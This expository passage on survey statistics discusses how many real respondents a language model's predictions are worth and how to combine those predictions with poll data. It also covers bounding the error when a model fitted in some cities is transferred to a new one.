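In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. They counted a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error was the same as that of a survey of r people picked at random. The models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models were trained. For a question to which 35% of people say yes, a survey of 23 people is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points.

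A planner can add the model to her own survey by treating its prediction as r extra respondents. With n real respondents, the combined estimate is worth n + r respondents on average. But the errors are concentrated in a few questions, and the worst tenth accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Suppose 50 interviews in the invented city give a bus share of 35%, and a model worth 23 respondents predicts 60% because it doesn't account for children. The combined estimate is 43%, which is worse than the interviews alone. Prediction-powered inference would have corrected this bias, but pooling the prediction with the interviews relies on the question being typical.

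Asking several models gives almost no protection, because they make the same mistakes. All 16 together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

Adding real poll results to the prompt helped much more than adding other models. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents. Adding 12 other models raised this by only 1.5. Putting the real results of three other questions from the same poll into the prompt raised it by 7, and including half of the poll raised it by 19.

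The largest gains came from predicting how a subgroup would answer once the result for the whole population was known. The same model was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the subgroup without the overall result, and of 163 members with it. Much of this gain comes from simple arithmetic. If a model predicts that 60% of the city and 40% of parents take the bus, but a passenger count shows that the city's share is 35%, the planner can keep the predicted gap of 20 points and estimate 15% for parents. The true figure is 11%, so the estimate is off by 4 points instead of 29, because the model overestimated both shares by similar amounts.

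Bang and colleagues also compared this with a standard form of partial pooling. With 25 real respondents from each subgroup and no language model, the estimates were at most as accurate as those from a survey of 46 respondents. With the language model and the overall result, they were as accurate as those from a survey of 186.

These results come mostly from political questions in one American poll. On the surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wide range of countries, the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents. The study also measured how well models predict shares, not how well they predict the response to a change. Wei and Zhu found that predictions usually helped less with estimating relationships between variables than with estimating averages, so a planner studying a fare cut would probably save fewer interviews than these figures suggest.

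### Forecasting the error

After using any of these remedies, the planner still needs to know how wrong the forecast might be. She can't rely on the model's own standard errors, because they are valid only if the new people are like those the model was fitted to. Andrews and colleagues, who compared theories of risk with black-box predictors, instead estimate the error from how badly models have transferred before.

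Suppose the planner has surveys from 11 other cities. She fits a model in each city, uses it to forecast the bus share in each of the other ten, and records the 110 errors. If 95% of the errors are below 12 percentage points, she might expect a model moved from one of these cities to a new one to have a 95% chance of being off by less than that.

As with the lottery data, the guaranteed figure is lower, because she has seen only 110 of the 132 possible transfers among 12 cities. If the new city comes from the same source as the others, the guarantee is

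0.95 × 110 / 132 = 79%

Adding cities would raise this figure, to 91% with 44 cities, but larger surveys in the same cities would not. The planner can use the same procedure to test a remedy, for instance by updating each borrowed model with 100 local interviews before she records its errors.

All of this depends on the new city not being special. Andrews and colleagues show how to relax this assumption if the planner can put a limit on how special it might be. Suppose any given kind of city is at most Γ times more likely, or Γ times less likely, to turn up as the new city than among the old ones. She then has to replace the 12 points with a larger figure, based on the least favourable weighting of the old cities that Γ allows. With n old cities, the guarantee becomes

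0.95 × (n − 1) / (n + Γ²)

With 11 cities and a Γ of 2, this is 63%. If the new city is of a kind that could never have appeared among the old ones, Γ has no limit and there is no guarantee. Reweighting failed for the same reason when the experiment included no parents.

The planner also cannot use surveys of 11 cities to forecast the error from moving a model from a campus to a city. For that, she would need surveys of both the campus and the surrounding city from a number of places. She could fit a model to each campus, test it on the surrounding city, and count each place as one observation. She would then have to assume that her own campus and city were not unusual among them.
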